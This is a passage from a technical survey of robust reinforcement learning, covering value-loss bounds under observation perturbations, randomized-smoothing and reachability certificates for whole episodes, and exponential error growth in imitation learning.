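For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802·R_max. Total discounted reward always lies between −100·R_max and 100·R_max, so no adversary can cause a loss of more than 200·R_max. The theorem therefore improves on this limit only if η is below 200/19,802, or about 0.0101.

Many policies for continuous control draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the observation. If the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian shifts by a small amount d and its standard deviation σ stays fixed, the total variation distance is about 0.4·d/σ. A total variation distance of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to a shift of only 2.5% of the standard deviation. A lemma in Zhang and colleagues' appendix omits the usual factor of ½, which would halve this shift. If a robot has six joints and all their commands shift equally, each command can shift by only about 1% of its standard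 deviation for the same total variation distance.

The constant also contains a small mistake, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) correct in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The loss has two parts. Different actions in the same states cost at most 2·R_max·η/(1 − γ). The perturbed agent also visits different states. In *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016), a lemma shows that the discounted distributions of visited states differ by at most γη/(1 − γ) in total variation, which adds at most 2·R_max·γη/(1 − γ)². Zhang and colleagues left out the division by 1 − γ in the first part. With it, the two parts add up to

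2·R_max·η/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000·R_max, a change of 1%. The mistake matters more with heavier discounting. Suppose the robot on the ledge earns R_max per step before it falls and −R_max from the fall onwards, with γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01. It loses 0.0792·R_max, which exceeds the published bound of 0.06·R_max but is within the corrected bound of 0.08·R_max.

Applying the coupling argument directly to discounted rewards gives a better bound for larger changes. The rewards at step t, counting from 0, can differ only if the two runs have disagreed by then, so the loss is at most the sum of 2·R_max·γ^t·(1 − (1 − η)^(t+1)) over all steps. This equals

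2·R_max·η / [(1 − γ)·(1 − γ + γη)].

The robot on the ledge loses exactly this amount, so no smaller bound can hold for all environments. The table compares the bounds for γ = 0.99, in multiples of R_max.

| Total variation η | Shift of a Gaussian mean, in standard deviations | Corrected theorem | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 200 | 100.5 |
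| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 1 | – | 20,000 | 200 |

The coupling bound never exceeds the largest possible loss, but it is close to that maximum even when the mean shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation.

### From observation errors to the bound

To apply the theorem, we need to know how much an observation error of size ε can change the action distribution. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy network's Lipschitz constant L for this. For a Gaussian policy, η is at most about 0.4·L·ε/σ. Zhang and colleagues tested walking robots with observation errors of 0.05. If such a robot's policy had a standard deviation of 0.5, L would have to be below about 0.25 for the theorem to be informative.

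Pedley and colleagues compute an upper limit on L by multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, cannot increase these norms, so it cannot raise the bound on value loss. This does not prove their conclusion that pruning never makes a policy less robust, because the actual loss under attack can rise while its upper bound falls.

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the theorem to justify rounding each observation to one of a few stored values. If the true and false observations round to the same value, the action distribution does not change. But the paper's bound takes the maximum over all states, including those at the boundary between two stored values, where a tiny error changes the rounded observation by a whole step. Rounding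 can therefore make the bound larger even if it helps in nearly every state.

### Averages instead of maxima

Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. Suppose an adversary can change the action distribution by 0.5 in one visited state out of a hundred and not at all in the others. The maximum is 0.5, which gives a bound of 10,000·R_max for γ = 0.99. The average is 0.005, which gives 100·R_max, half of the largest possible loss. Researchers can estimate this average from episodes without an attack, though a finite sample may miss a rare, sensitive state.

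We can estimate the value loss in a similar way, from the advantages of the perturbed actions in the states that the undisturbed agent visits. This estimate has an error because the performance difference lemma uses the states that the perturbed agent visits. Achiam's bound on this error is roughly proportional to η². For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the estimate is within 4·R_max of the true loss, which could be as high as 18.2·R_max.

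Andam and colleagues use a looser form of this bound. Its error term is 2γ·A_max/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance, where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. For γ = 0.99, this improves on the corrected theorem only if A_max is below about R_max, which is rare because an advantage includes all the later consequences of an action. They use the bound to explain the penalties that make policies robust in training, which a later section covers.

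### Longer episodes and smaller growth

Researchers who train language models need the same error term, because they judge an updated model partly from answers that an earlier version wrote. Each token is an action, so an episode consisting of one answer can have thousands of steps. Rewards are usually not discounted, so 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this factor with the number of steps T and finds that, for long answers, bounds based on the average change are tighter than those based on the maximum.

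The standard coupling argument limits the error of such an estimate to 2T(T − 1)·ε², where ε is the largest total variation distance at any step and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a bound that grows more slowly by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence adds up over successive steps, so if it is at most δ per step, it is at most tδ after t steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, or √(tδ/2) after t steps. The bound on the error then grows as T^1.5 instead of T².

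This step also improves the bound on lost reward for Gaussian policies. If the mean shifts by 2.5% of the standard deviation at every step, δ is about 0.0003. After 100 steps, the divergence limits the total variation distance to 0.125, while coupling allows 0.63. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on lost reward over those 100 steps falls from about 37 to 8.4. The bound can be this much smaller because the policy's own randomness hides much of the perturbation. Over 100 steps, shifts in the same direction add up to 2.5 standard deviations, while the random parts of the actions typically add up to 10.

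The improvement depends on the kind of randomness. The undisturbed robot on the ledge never steps off, so its actions contain no noise that would make the perturbed robot's mistakes harder to detect. The divergence per step is therefore about η instead of being on the order of η², and √(tη/2) is larger than tη while tη is below one half.

Tighter bounds are possible when perturbations affect only a few steps. If the divergence over the whole episode is at most D, the state distributions never differ by more than √(D/2), however long the episode is. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses this to derive an error bound that grows only linearly with T. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also derives a linear bound, using the fact that total variation distance cannot exceed 1. This bound is tighter than the quadratic one for large changes or long horizons, but looser for small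 changes.

### Why the dynamics do not appear

None of these bounds contains a Lipschitz constant or a growth factor for the dynamics, because applying the same transition rule to two distributions of states cannot increase the total variation distance between them. *FERPO* (2026) includes this fact as a step in a proof. Suppose 90% of the paired runs are in the same state at some step. If both agents then take the same action, those pairs stay together, whether the dynamics shrink distances or double them. The other 10% may move further apart, but the bound already counts them as completely different.

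The distance between actions does not appear in these bounds either. Total variation depends only on whether two actions are the same, so a steering angle of 10 degrees differs as much from 10.001 degrees as from 90.

The three systems from the first section had growth factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and action deviations of up to 0.01. If the policies add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their actions, the total variation distance is 0.04 in all three systems. For γ = 0.99, the coupling bound is then 161·R_max in each, although their drift differs greatly. The bound holds even for the unstable system, where the noise alone makes the state diverge and the undisturbed agent also loses most of its reward.

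The bound can be tighter when the influence of earlier states fades over time. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) bounds the difference between the long-run distributions that two policies produce. The bound is roughly the difference between the policies times the number of steps this influence takes to fade. If the influence of the starting state falls by a tenth per step and the policies differ by 0.001, the formula (with its other constant set to 1) bounds the total variation distance at 0.08, however long the system runs. The coupling bound passes that value after about 80 steps and keeps rising.

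### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy takes one action in each state. If an observation error changes this action at all, the total variation distance is 1, and the theorem's bound on the loss is at its largest. This rules out using the theorem directly for most certified continuous policies, because their certificates allow small changes in the action.

Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same problem. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that has to reproduce a smooth function from n exact samples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability that it disagrees with the function is still 1. Rounding the actions to a finite list would make exact agreement possible, but the rounding errors can then grow exponentially, as a later section explains.

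In their analysis of deterministic policies, Zhang and colleagues make the theorem usable by adding Gaussian noise to the actions. The result then applies to the noisy policy. More noise lowers the total variation distance but makes the robot's movements less precise.

### Distances that account for the size of an error

The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two deterministic actions, it is the distance between them. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it is the distance between their means. A small action deviation therefore gives a small Wasserstein distance, but using it to bound lost reward requires an assumption about how much a small deviation can affect reward.

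One option is to assume that similar actions lead to similar distributions of next states. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, extend Zhang and colleagues' theorem to deterministic policies in this way. They assume that an action change of size U changes the reward by at most L_r·U and the distribution of the next state by at most L_P·U in total variation. For rewards between 0 and R_max, their bound on the value loss is

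U·[L_r + γ·L_P·R_max/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ).

The second assumption fails for deterministic dynamics. Two slightly different torques produce slightly different next states, so the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is again 1. The assumption can hold if the environment is noisy. Suppose the action shifts the next state directly and the environment then adds Gaussian noise. For γ = 0.99, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only if U is less than about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. This is the same limit as for a Gaussian policy, with the environment's noise in place of the policy's.

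Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, make a similar assumption in a lemma about the shift in visited states, and they note that continuous control tasks often violate it. Their method works backward from a tolerated value loss to calculate how large an error each part of the observation may contain. It uses the undisturbed agent's states and adds a penalty on the change in the action distribution, and they tune the penalty's weight. They prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance. But if γ is 0.99 and no advantage exceeds 1, the weight they use for a standard policy on a one-legged robot gives a limit of about 3.3 million, so any practical control over the loss has to come from tuning the weight.

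The other option is to assume that the value changes smoothly with the action. If Q(s, a) changes by at most L_Q per unit of action, an action deviation of at most U costs at most L_Q·U at each step. The performance difference lemma then gives

value loss ≤ L_Q·U/(1 − γ).

A per-step certificate supplies U if it holds in every state the perturbed agent visits. In the two-step example, which has no discounting, Q changes by 3 per unit of action at the first step and by 1 at the second. With U = 0.5, the bound is 0.5·3 + 0.5·1 = 2, which equals the loss.

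L_Q depends on the dynamics. In the first section's three systems, without noise and with a reward of −|s| at each step, an action error of size e displaces the next state by e, the one after that by k·e, and so on. With discounting, L_Q is therefore γ/(1 − γk). For γ = 0.99 and U = 0.01, the bound on the value loss is about 9.1 for k = 0.9 and 99 for k = 1.0, and the worst errors cause exactly these losses if the episode starts at zero. For k = 1.1, L_Q is infinite because the drift grows faster than the discounting shrinks it.

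Simchowitz and colleagues prove that L_Q is finite whenever the closed loop is incrementally stable in the exponential sense, with constants C and ρ. If the cost changes by at most 1 per unit of state or action and the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, then L_Q is at most C·(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ). For k = 0.9, this bound is 21, while the true value without discounting is 10. The bound also requires the cost to change gradually. If the reward is 1 for staying within a boundary and 0 for crossing it, an arbitrarily small action error at the boundary can change the total reward by a large amount.

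In imitation learning, this bound can use the learner's action errors in the expert's states, the errors that training measures. But L_Q then describes the learner's closed loop, so that loop has to be stable. Simchowitz and colleagues give two linear systems, each with a policy that stabilizes it, where swapping the policies destabilizes both loops. If the expert's demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is in, the learner may copy the expert closely and still have no finite L_Q that holds for every horizon.

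## Certificates for whole episodes

The bounds in the previous section depend on one number, the change in the action distribution. Researchers can prove more about a particular trained policy by running it many times, or by tracing every state it could reach. These certificates cover a whole episode and bound either its total reward or its states. Reward certificates can cover hundreds of steps, but certificates for the states of simulated robots can become useless within 10 or 20 steps.

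### Bounding one action with intervals

Both kinds build on methods for certifying a single action. Interval bound propagation takes the range of readings that an adversary could produce and carries it through the network layer by layer. Suppose the true reading is 1 and the adversary can change it by up to 0.1, so the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One hidden unit computes 2x − 1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another outputs x. If the action is the first unit's output minus the second's, it lies between 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 and 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

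This range is valid but three times too wide. Both units receive the same x, so the action is x − 1 and stays between −0.1 and 0.1. A slower method called CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions of the input. The two terms then cancel, so CROWN finds the true range.

If the network estimates a value for each of several discrete actions, the best action is certain to stay the same when its lowest possible value exceeds the highest possible value of every other action. CARRL, which Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How introduced in 2019, uses such bounds to choose actions. As Li and colleagues describe it, the agent computes each action's lowest possible value and takes the action with the highest one. If braking has a value between 5 and 6 and steering a value between 3 and 9, the agent brakes. But these values are the network's own estimates, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021)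 point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that bounding them does not bound the reward the agent collects.

### Bounding one action with random noise

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's weights. In CROP, Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and average the values that the network gives to each action. The agent takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's values run from 0 to 1. The action cannot change if the observation error is smaller than

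r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An observation error of size r changes each Φ⁻¹(q) by at most r/σ. The best action can fall by this much while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the two cannot meet until 2r/σ equals the original gap.

For example, if σ is 0.1 and three actions have averages of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the best action stays the best under errors below 0.014. More noise increases r for a given gap, but it also tends to narrow the gap between the actions' averages. Because these averages come from a finite number of samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

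### Searching all the episodes an error could cause

The step-by-step argument for an unchanged reward fails if even one state is uncertified. CROP can continue past such a state by working out which other actions the agent could take there. Comparing the best action with the third-best in the same formula gives a radius of 0.039, so an error of 0.03 can switch the agent to the second-best action but not to the third-best.

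The search starts with the undisturbed episode. At each state, it adds a branch for every action that an error of size ε could cause, and it follows each branch to the end. The lowest total reward among these branches is a certified lower bound for that ε. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and explores the new branches. The search only works in deterministic environments, because each action has to lead to a single next state. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, although the search prunes the tree and stores earlier results.

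Wu and colleagues tested agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, a road-crossing video game, the certified reward of the most robust agents equalled their reward under a real attack over a wide range of error sizes. The certificate was exact there, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed a reward the agent actually received under attack. On Pong, the search gave nonzero bounds only for small errors and little smoothing noise.

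### Smoothing the whole episode

CROP's other approach treats the total reward as a function of all the observation errors in the episode. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation, and the researchers measure its rewards over many runs. If each of H observations may be off by ε, the complete list of errors has a length of up to ε·√H. For 1,000 steps with an error of 0.01 each, this is

√(1,000 · 0.01²) = 0.316.

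Wu and colleagues first bound the average reward using a Lipschitz constant of 0.8/σ times the range of possible total rewards. The total variation distance between two shifted Gaussians would give half this constant. Their tighter bound guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the undisturbed reward at percentile Φ(−ε·√H/σ). If ε is 0.001, H is 1,000 and σ is 0.1, this is the 38th percentile. If ε is 0.01 instead, it is below the 0.1th percentile, so the guaranteed reward is only about that of the worst undisturbed episode in a thousand.

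The proof assumes that the adversary fixes its list of errors before the episode starts. But suppose the noise at the first step makes a car steer left. An adversary that sees this can choose the next false reading to make the car turn further left, and it would have chosen the opposite reading if the car had gone right, so the second error depends on the first noise. This happens even if the adversary looks only at the current state, because earlier noise helps determine that state.

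Ordinary smoothing proofs compare two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the true observations and the other on the false ones. An adversary that reacts can split or bend the second distribution, so the comparison no longer applies.

### Policy Smoothing and the adaptive adversary

Kumar and colleagues solved this problem with Policy Smoothing, in which the agent also adds Gaussian noise to each observation. Their adversary has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of its squared errors. It can react to everything that has happened and spend the budget whenever it likes. If the agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, its success probability under attack is at least

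Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof first replaces an adversary that makes random choices with a deterministic one, which does at least as well by always making the best of those choices. It then applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. For a given attack, the lemma shows that the most vulnerable outcome with probability p without the attack consists of the noise sequences whose probability falls by the largest factor.

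The final step works backwards from the end of the episode. Given everything before the last two errors, the remaining noise is Gaussian, and the attack only shifts its centre. The noise has equal spread in all directions, so only the length of the shift matters. We can therefore move the last error's share of the budget to the error before it without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation and leaves a single Gaussian shifted by B, which gives the formula. A one-step game reaches the bound exactly, so no better bound holds for all environments.

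The theorem also extends CROP's percentile bound to reacting adversaries, with B = ε·√H. The table shows what the theorem guarantees for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, if σ is 0.1 and each reading may be off by up to 0.01.

| Steps | Budget B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 74% |
| 250 | 0.158 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 6% |

To keep the same guarantee in longer episodes, σ has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, and eventually the noise stops the agent from doing its task. The budget also covers all parts of an observation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 image by 1/255 uses 0.329, slightly more than the 1,000 small errors in the table.

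Kumar and colleagues estimated the undisturbed rewards from 10,000 episodes per environment and calculated the certificates with 95% confidence. The times below are based on their time per episode and assume that the episodes run one after another on a single graphics card.

| Environment | Steps per episode | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | up to 200 | 22–33 minutes |
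| Pong, one round | about 100 | 63–77 minutes |
| Mountain Car (reaching a hilltop) | up to 999 | 1.9–2.5 hours |
| Freeway | 250 | 3.8 hours |
| Pong, full game | until one side has 21 points | 11–13 hours |

On CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward under any attack than ordinary agents earned under an actual one. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the agents earned much more than their certificates guaranteed, which could mean that the certificates are loose or that the attack was weak.

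The method gave no useful certificate for a full game of Pong. The bound must also hold in environments where one early error affects all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong barely depends on the one before. An adversary needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to do the same damage in every round, but the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

### Certifying the average reward by optimization

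When the total reward can take many values, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each value and combine the results into a bound on the average. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) solves an optimization problem instead. The budget and the noise limit the divergence between the distributions of episodes with and without an attack, and ReCePS looks for the distribution within this limit that has the lowest average reward. This problem has infinitely many unknowns, so Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to solve an equivalent problem with only two. They then use 10,000 episodes to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

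They report higher certified rewards than Policy Smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, although the advantage shrinks as σ grows. Once the episodes have been run, the calculation takes 0.016 seconds per budget on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for Policy Smoothing. On Freeway, both methods take about 0.03 seconds per budget.

With unlimited episodes, a correct version of ReCePS could not give a higher bound than Policy Smoothing. The worst-case attack behind Kumar and colleagues' bound produces one of the distributions that ReCePS has to allow, so ReCePS's minimum over those distributions cannot be higher than that bound. Any real advantage must come from how the two methods handle finite samples, which can make a large difference. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, a standard margin for the probability of a low reward is 1.6 percentage points, and for B = σ the formula turns this into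 13 points.

ReCePS can also certify an agent against an adversary that changes a limited number of its actions. The agent deliberately takes a wrong action with some probability, for example 0.1. If there are two available actions at each step, changing the agent's choice at one step makes any particular sequence of actions at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely. A failure that happens in 0.1% of normal episodes can therefore happen in at most 8.1% of episodes when the adversary changes two of the agent's actions. Mu and colleagues use a more refined calculation and find that more randomness improves robustness on CartPole.

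Li and colleagues later extended ReCePS to people who care about bad outcomes more than the average. They certify the exponential utility

(1/β)·log E[exp(β·R)],

where R is the total reward and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable rewards lower it. If R is 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.9, but its utility at β = −0.6 is 0.87.

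Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary average. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The reason is easier to see in a simpler problem, where an agent reads a machine's wear and decides when to repair it. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change its decision, but too much caution leads to unnecessary repairs.

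They tested budgets between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.05 on Lunar Lander, so a budget of 0.3 is six standard deviations. At that budget, an outcome that occurs in 9,999 of 10,000 undisturbed episodes has a guaranteed probability of only about 1%. The certificate therefore depends almost entirely on the lowest rewards over most of the tested range. Risk-averse training probably has an advantage at large budgets because it improves the worst cases.

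Both ReCePS and its extension assume that the adversary spends its whole budget on the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this error affects everything afterwards, but that does not rule out a more damaging attack later. Kumar and colleagues' theorem closes this gap for Gaussian noise by limiting how much a reacting adversary can change the probability of any outcome. This limit implies the divergence bounds for observation errors that both methods need.

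None of these certificates bounds the states themselves. CartPole gives one point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. An agent certified to average at least 190 points out of 200 could have its cart at either end of the track, and it could drop the pole early in some episodes.

### Following the set of possible states

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states, computes every state that the policy and the dynamics could produce from it at the next step, and repeats this up to the horizon. If none of the resulting sets touches a forbidden region, the policy is safe for that many steps. The designed tubes described earlier limit drift through feedback and planning margins chosen in advance, whereas reachability analysis measures how far the states can spread under a finished policy.

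Computing the exact sets takes too much computation for most neural networks, so researchers enclose the sets in larger, simpler shapes. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of doing this on a system with exactly known dynamics and two state variables, position and velocity. The last column shows how much the computed sets exceed the true ones.

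| Method | Running time | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Network and dynamics separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Together, linear programming | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Together, linear programming, 16 starting subsets | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Together, semidefinite programming | 43 s | 207 |
| Together, semidefinite programming, with splitting | 670 s | 12 |

The first method computes the range of possible actions and allows every action in that range from every state. For a policy that brakes at high speed and accelerates at low speed, it would therefore also allow acceleration at high speed. The other methods analyse the network and the dynamics together, which keeps the link between each state and its actions. Everett and colleagues' method, which uses linear programming, keeps that link by bounding the policy with linear functions of the state. Splitting the starting set helps this method because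 linear bounds fit the network more closely over a small region.

### The wrapping effect

As an earlier section explained, computed boxes can expand while the true trajectories converge, and they can expand quickly even with the exact policy and dynamics. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks its distance from the origin by a tenth. An upright square of starting states becomes a smaller square standing on one corner. The smallest upright box containing it is 1.27 times as wide as the original square, because the rotation adds a factor of √2 and the shrinking a factor of 0.9. The next step starts from this whole box, so the width grows by the same factor again.

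After 20 steps, the true set is about an eighth of its starting width, but the box is about 125 times its starting width. This growth is called the wrapping effect. It comes from enclosing the set in a new shape at every step, which loses the link between the state variables from one step to the next. The separate method in the table has a different error, because it loses the link between state and action within a single step.

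A better shape can remove it. A 45-degree turn maps a regular octagon onto itself, so an octagon in this example would shrink by a tenth per step, as the true states do. Everett and colleagues' method allows such shapes, but the user has to choose the directions of their sides in advance. Simulations can help reveal an overestimate, because the true set must contain every state a simulated run reaches. If the box keeps growing while the simulated states stay close together, the growth may come from the enclosures, though it could also be real drift that the simulations missed.

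### Training policies that are easier to certify

Yang and colleagues use reachable sets to train policies in a framework called CAROL. CAROL learns a model of the environment and uses it to compute boxes of possible observations, actions, states and rewards. In their two-step example, where observations can be off by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the second state between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3. The total reward then lies between 4 and 8. The lower limit equals the true worst case because all the quantities in this example rise and fall together.

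Training penalizes the gap between the ordinary reward and this lower limit, using fast interval bounds. The final certificate uses the tighter CROWN bounds. Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots, with errors of up to 1/255, or about 0.004, in each reading. The certified rewards deteriorated as the horizon grew, and were no longer good at 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, or at 20 steps for the half-cheetah. A standard episode in these tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps.

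Yang and colleagues attribute this to both the accumulated effect of the attack and the overestimate. Their attack tests suggest that the overestimate accounts for a large part of it. They gave Ant false readings chosen to change its actions as much as possible, with errors of up to 0.05, about 13 times larger than those in the certificate. Its average reward over full episodes fell only from 5,697 to 5,362. A stronger attack might do more damage, but ten steps of much smaller errors are unlikely to cause a loss close to what the certificate has to allow.

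Methods that bound only the effect of each step during training produced policies with lower certified rewards than CAROL's, but those policies often did about as well under attack. SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues' method for limiting how much each action can change, earned an average reward of 5,327 under attack on Ant and beat CAROL on the two-legged walker by 4,444 to 3,774. A policy can therefore be robust in practice even when its reachable sets are too loose to certify that robustness.

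A reachable set is valid only for the dynamics used to compute it. Everett and colleagues allow for bounded noise, but if a robot carries more weight than their model includes, its true state can lie outside every computed set. CAROL learns its dynamics model, so it widens each box by a measured model error. In the reported tests, that allowance covers the true error at each step with 90% probability. If misses are independent, the probability of covering every step is 35% over ten steps and 12% over twenty. Yang and colleagues' theorem subtracts a penalty for such misses from the certified reward, and this penalty grows with the horizon even when the policy corrects every error.

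## Exponential error growth in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert from recordings. Its training error is its average action deviation from the expert in the states the expert visited, and researchers can measure its drift separately by letting it act on its own. Comparing the two shows how much the closed loop amplifies small action errors. The amplification can be exponential in the horizon, even if the system and the expert's closed loop are both stable.

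### Two systems with the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with the two linear systems mentioned earlier. Each has two state variables, x and y, and two actions, u and v. Setting the one free parameter in their formulas to 0.4 gives

System 1: x' = 1.4·x + 0.6·y + u and y' = −0.6·x + 0.2·y + v

System 2: x' = −0.9·x + 0.6·y + u and y' = 0.2·y + v

Both systems return to zero without control. In system 1, x would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back.

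The expert in system 1 uses u = −1.4·x − 0.6·y and v = 0.6·x. The expert in system 2 uses u = 0.9·x − 0.6·y and v = 0. In its own system, each expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its size at every step. Both systems and both experts' closed loops are therefore incrementally stable.

Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then take the actions u = −0.6·y and v = 0, so x stays at zero and y shrinks. Their recordings are identical and contain no information about how to respond when x is not zero.

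Near zero, a smooth policy that matches these recordings has the form u = a·x − 0.6·y for some number a. The terms in y cancel, which leaves x' = (1.4 + a)·x in system 1 and x' = (a − 0.9)·x in system 2. For x to shrink, a has to lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1, and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes x grow in at least one system.

| Learner's a | Factor on x in system 1 | Factor on x in system 2 |
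|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 (expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 |

The best compromise is a = −0.25, but even then an error of 0.001 in x grows to more than 1 after 50 steps. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert's response to y. In system 1, copying that response removes the effect of y on x that kept the system stable.

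A learner can recover a linear rule exactly from noise-free recordings, so the proof needs another source of error. In the full construction, half the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action is a complicated smooth function of the state and moves the system exactly to zero. The learner can only approximate this function, so its first action leaves the system at a small nonzero x. These expert episodes stay at zero after the first action, so they contain no examples of how to correct that x.

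### The lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a family of such problems. With n demonstrations, a suitable learning method can reach a training error of order ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of inputs to the complicated function and s measures its smoothness. But for every method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected excess cost of at least

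C·min(1.05^T·ε_n, 1/(M·L²)),

where T is the horizon, C is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state and how sharply it curves. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n falls as 1/n, each additional 100 steps requires 131 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same.

A policy is simple if it has no memory, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The result covers every way of learning such a policy from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. It assumes that the learning algorithm is not given the dynamics, because an algorithm given the dynamics of system 1 could restrict its search to policies that stabilize system 1.

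Policies that aren't simple can escape this construction. Alternating between the two experts brings x to zero within two steps in either system, because one of the two is the right expert for that system. A policy could also choose between them by tossing a coin at every step. After ten steps, x would be nonzero in only one episode out of 1,024, although in that episode it would have grown about 4,000-fold. Such rare failures add little to the average cost because the cost per step is capped.

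Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result for a broader class of smooth, memoryless policies with state-dependent noise. Under an error measure that gives more weight to rare large errors, either the error still grows exponentially, or it falls more slowly than the training error as the number of demonstrations increases.

They also simulated the construction. As a neural network trained by ordinary imitation, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its drift increased. Random actions caused more drift at first, but the system's own stability kept that drift from building up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Diffusion Policy, whose noise can depend on the state, drifted less than ordinary imitation, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. The system was designed to be difficult, so the simulation doesn't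 show how often robots face anything like it.

### Unstable systems and better demonstrations

If the system is unstable without feedback, exponential error growth can be unavoidable whatever policy the learner chooses. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable systems that the expert stabilizes, but where every learner, even one with memory, can have an excess cost of at least C·min(2^T·ε_n, 1). Their proof requires more state variables for longer horizons, about 24 for ten steps and 43 for a hundred. In a one-dimensional unstable system, the alternating strategy can still work.

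More varied demonstrations can help even if the system is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of ordinary imitation grows only linearly with the horizon if the training error is small enough, the expert stabilizes the system, both policies are smooth, and the expert's states have a smooth, spread-out probability density at every step after the first. Two smooth policies that agree closely throughout a region must also respond similarly to small displacements within it. In the two-system example, demonstrations at many values of x, rather than only at x = 0, would show whether the expert responds with −1.4·x or 0.9·x.

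### Why discrete actions escape

When actions come from a finite list, a learner can copy the expert exactly in most states, so Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is useful. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra improved on this bound for learners that maximize the probability of the recorded actions. Cao and Xie (2026) summarize the result in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. For a deterministic expert, the lost reward is of order T·log(N)/n, where N is the number of candidate policies. The total reward can be as high as T, so the fraction lost does not depend on the horizon.

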